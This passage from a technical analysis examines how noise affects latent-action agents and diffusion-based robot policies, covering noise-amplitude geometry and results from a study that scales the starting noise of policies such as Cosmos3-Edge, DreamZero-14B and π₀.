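Without noise, the agent found wood in 86% of episodes and collected 4.5 pieces on average, compared with 25% and 0.3 for a random agent. As the noise level k rose from 0 to 1, performance fell smoothly to about that of the random agent. Each noise level had 200 episodes.

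The scale of k hides how strong the noise is. The noise vector has a length of about √32 = 5.7, while z has length one, so the relative amplitude is

α = 5.7k / (1 − k).

The noise vector is as long as the signal at k = 0.15 and 5.7 times as long at k = 0.5. For two perpendicular latent actions, the noisy state is closer to the wrong one with probability Φ(−(1 − k)/(k√2)), which is 0.003% at k = 0.15, 5% at k = 0.3 and 24% at k = 0.5. Confusing two examples does no harm if both belong to the same command, so the lookup recovers the right command more often than the right vector.

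The formula gives a smooth decline even for two isolated actions with nothing meaningful between them, because the curve averages over many all-or-nothing choices. Ayalew and colleagues take the decline as a sign that neighbouring latent actions stand for similar behaviour and that useful information is spread through the space, but it cannot establish either. Testing these claims would require checking whether the wrong commands tend to resemble the right ones.

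The experiment cannot show how much the snapping helps either, because every condition used it. Crafter accepts only discrete commands, so some conversion is unavoidable. A robot arm with continuous controls would allow a fair comparison between snapping and passing the noisy values straight to a trained decoder. CLAW is also protected because the agent sees a new image after each step, so it can still choose correctly after a wrong command.

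### When noise is the expected input

Training on noise also protects against it, as with noisy bottlenecks, but the protection can be surprisingly narrow. Many current robot policies start with a random Gaussian vector and, guided by camera images, turn it step by step into a short sequence of actions. Some also generate a video of the predicted outcome. These policies receive Gaussian noise throughout training, and that noise carries no information about the task.

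In *LoRN*, Liu, Anwar and colleagues (2026) multiplied this starting noise by a factor c and measured how often the robot succeeded. All four policies they tested failed once c was far enough from 1. Cosmos3-Edge failed when c was below 0.95 or above 1.05. DreamZero-14B kept its success rate for c between 0.1 and 1.2 but failed by c = 1.5.

Reducing the noise did not make Cosmos3-Edge more reliable. When Liu and colleagues used an existing method to choose the starting noise for its video input, the chosen noise vectors were 0.3% of the usual length, and the robot never succeeded.

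Geometry partly explains the narrow band. The length of a Gaussian vector with N coordinates varies by a fraction of about 1/√(2N). The video noise of Cosmos3-Edge has 506,880 coordinates, so its length varied by about 0.1% during training, and a 5% change was far outside the training range. But DreamZero-14B tolerated noise at a tenth of the usual length, even though its noise has 112,640 coordinates and varied in length by only about 0.2% during training, so geometry cannot be the whole explanation. The two policies also performed different tasks in this test, which may account for part of the gap.

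Noise of the right length can still make a policy fail. In a test with π₀, another robot policy, Liu and colleagues replaced the usual noise with vectors of normal length drawn from a small subspace. When the subspace was random, success hardly changed, going from 29% to 28.6% on one task and from 71% to 69% on another. When each vector repeated the same short pattern across all the time steps, success fell to 4% and 24% on the same tasks. The policy had learned from noise that varied independently from one time step to the next.

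The language models that re-read their prompt also start from random states of almost constant length, because those states have thousands of dimensions. Training on them therefore gives no direct practice with states 50 times as long. If training on noise were the only protection, we might expect these models to fail as Cosmos3-Edge does. Their tolerance at α = 50 suggests that the architecture also helps, through normalisation, the repeated supply of the prompt, or both. Robot policies also receive their camera images separately from the noise, so a second route to the input does not guarantee tolerance. One possible reason is that each of their steps removes a preset amount of noise, which leaves an error when the starting noise is too long or too short.
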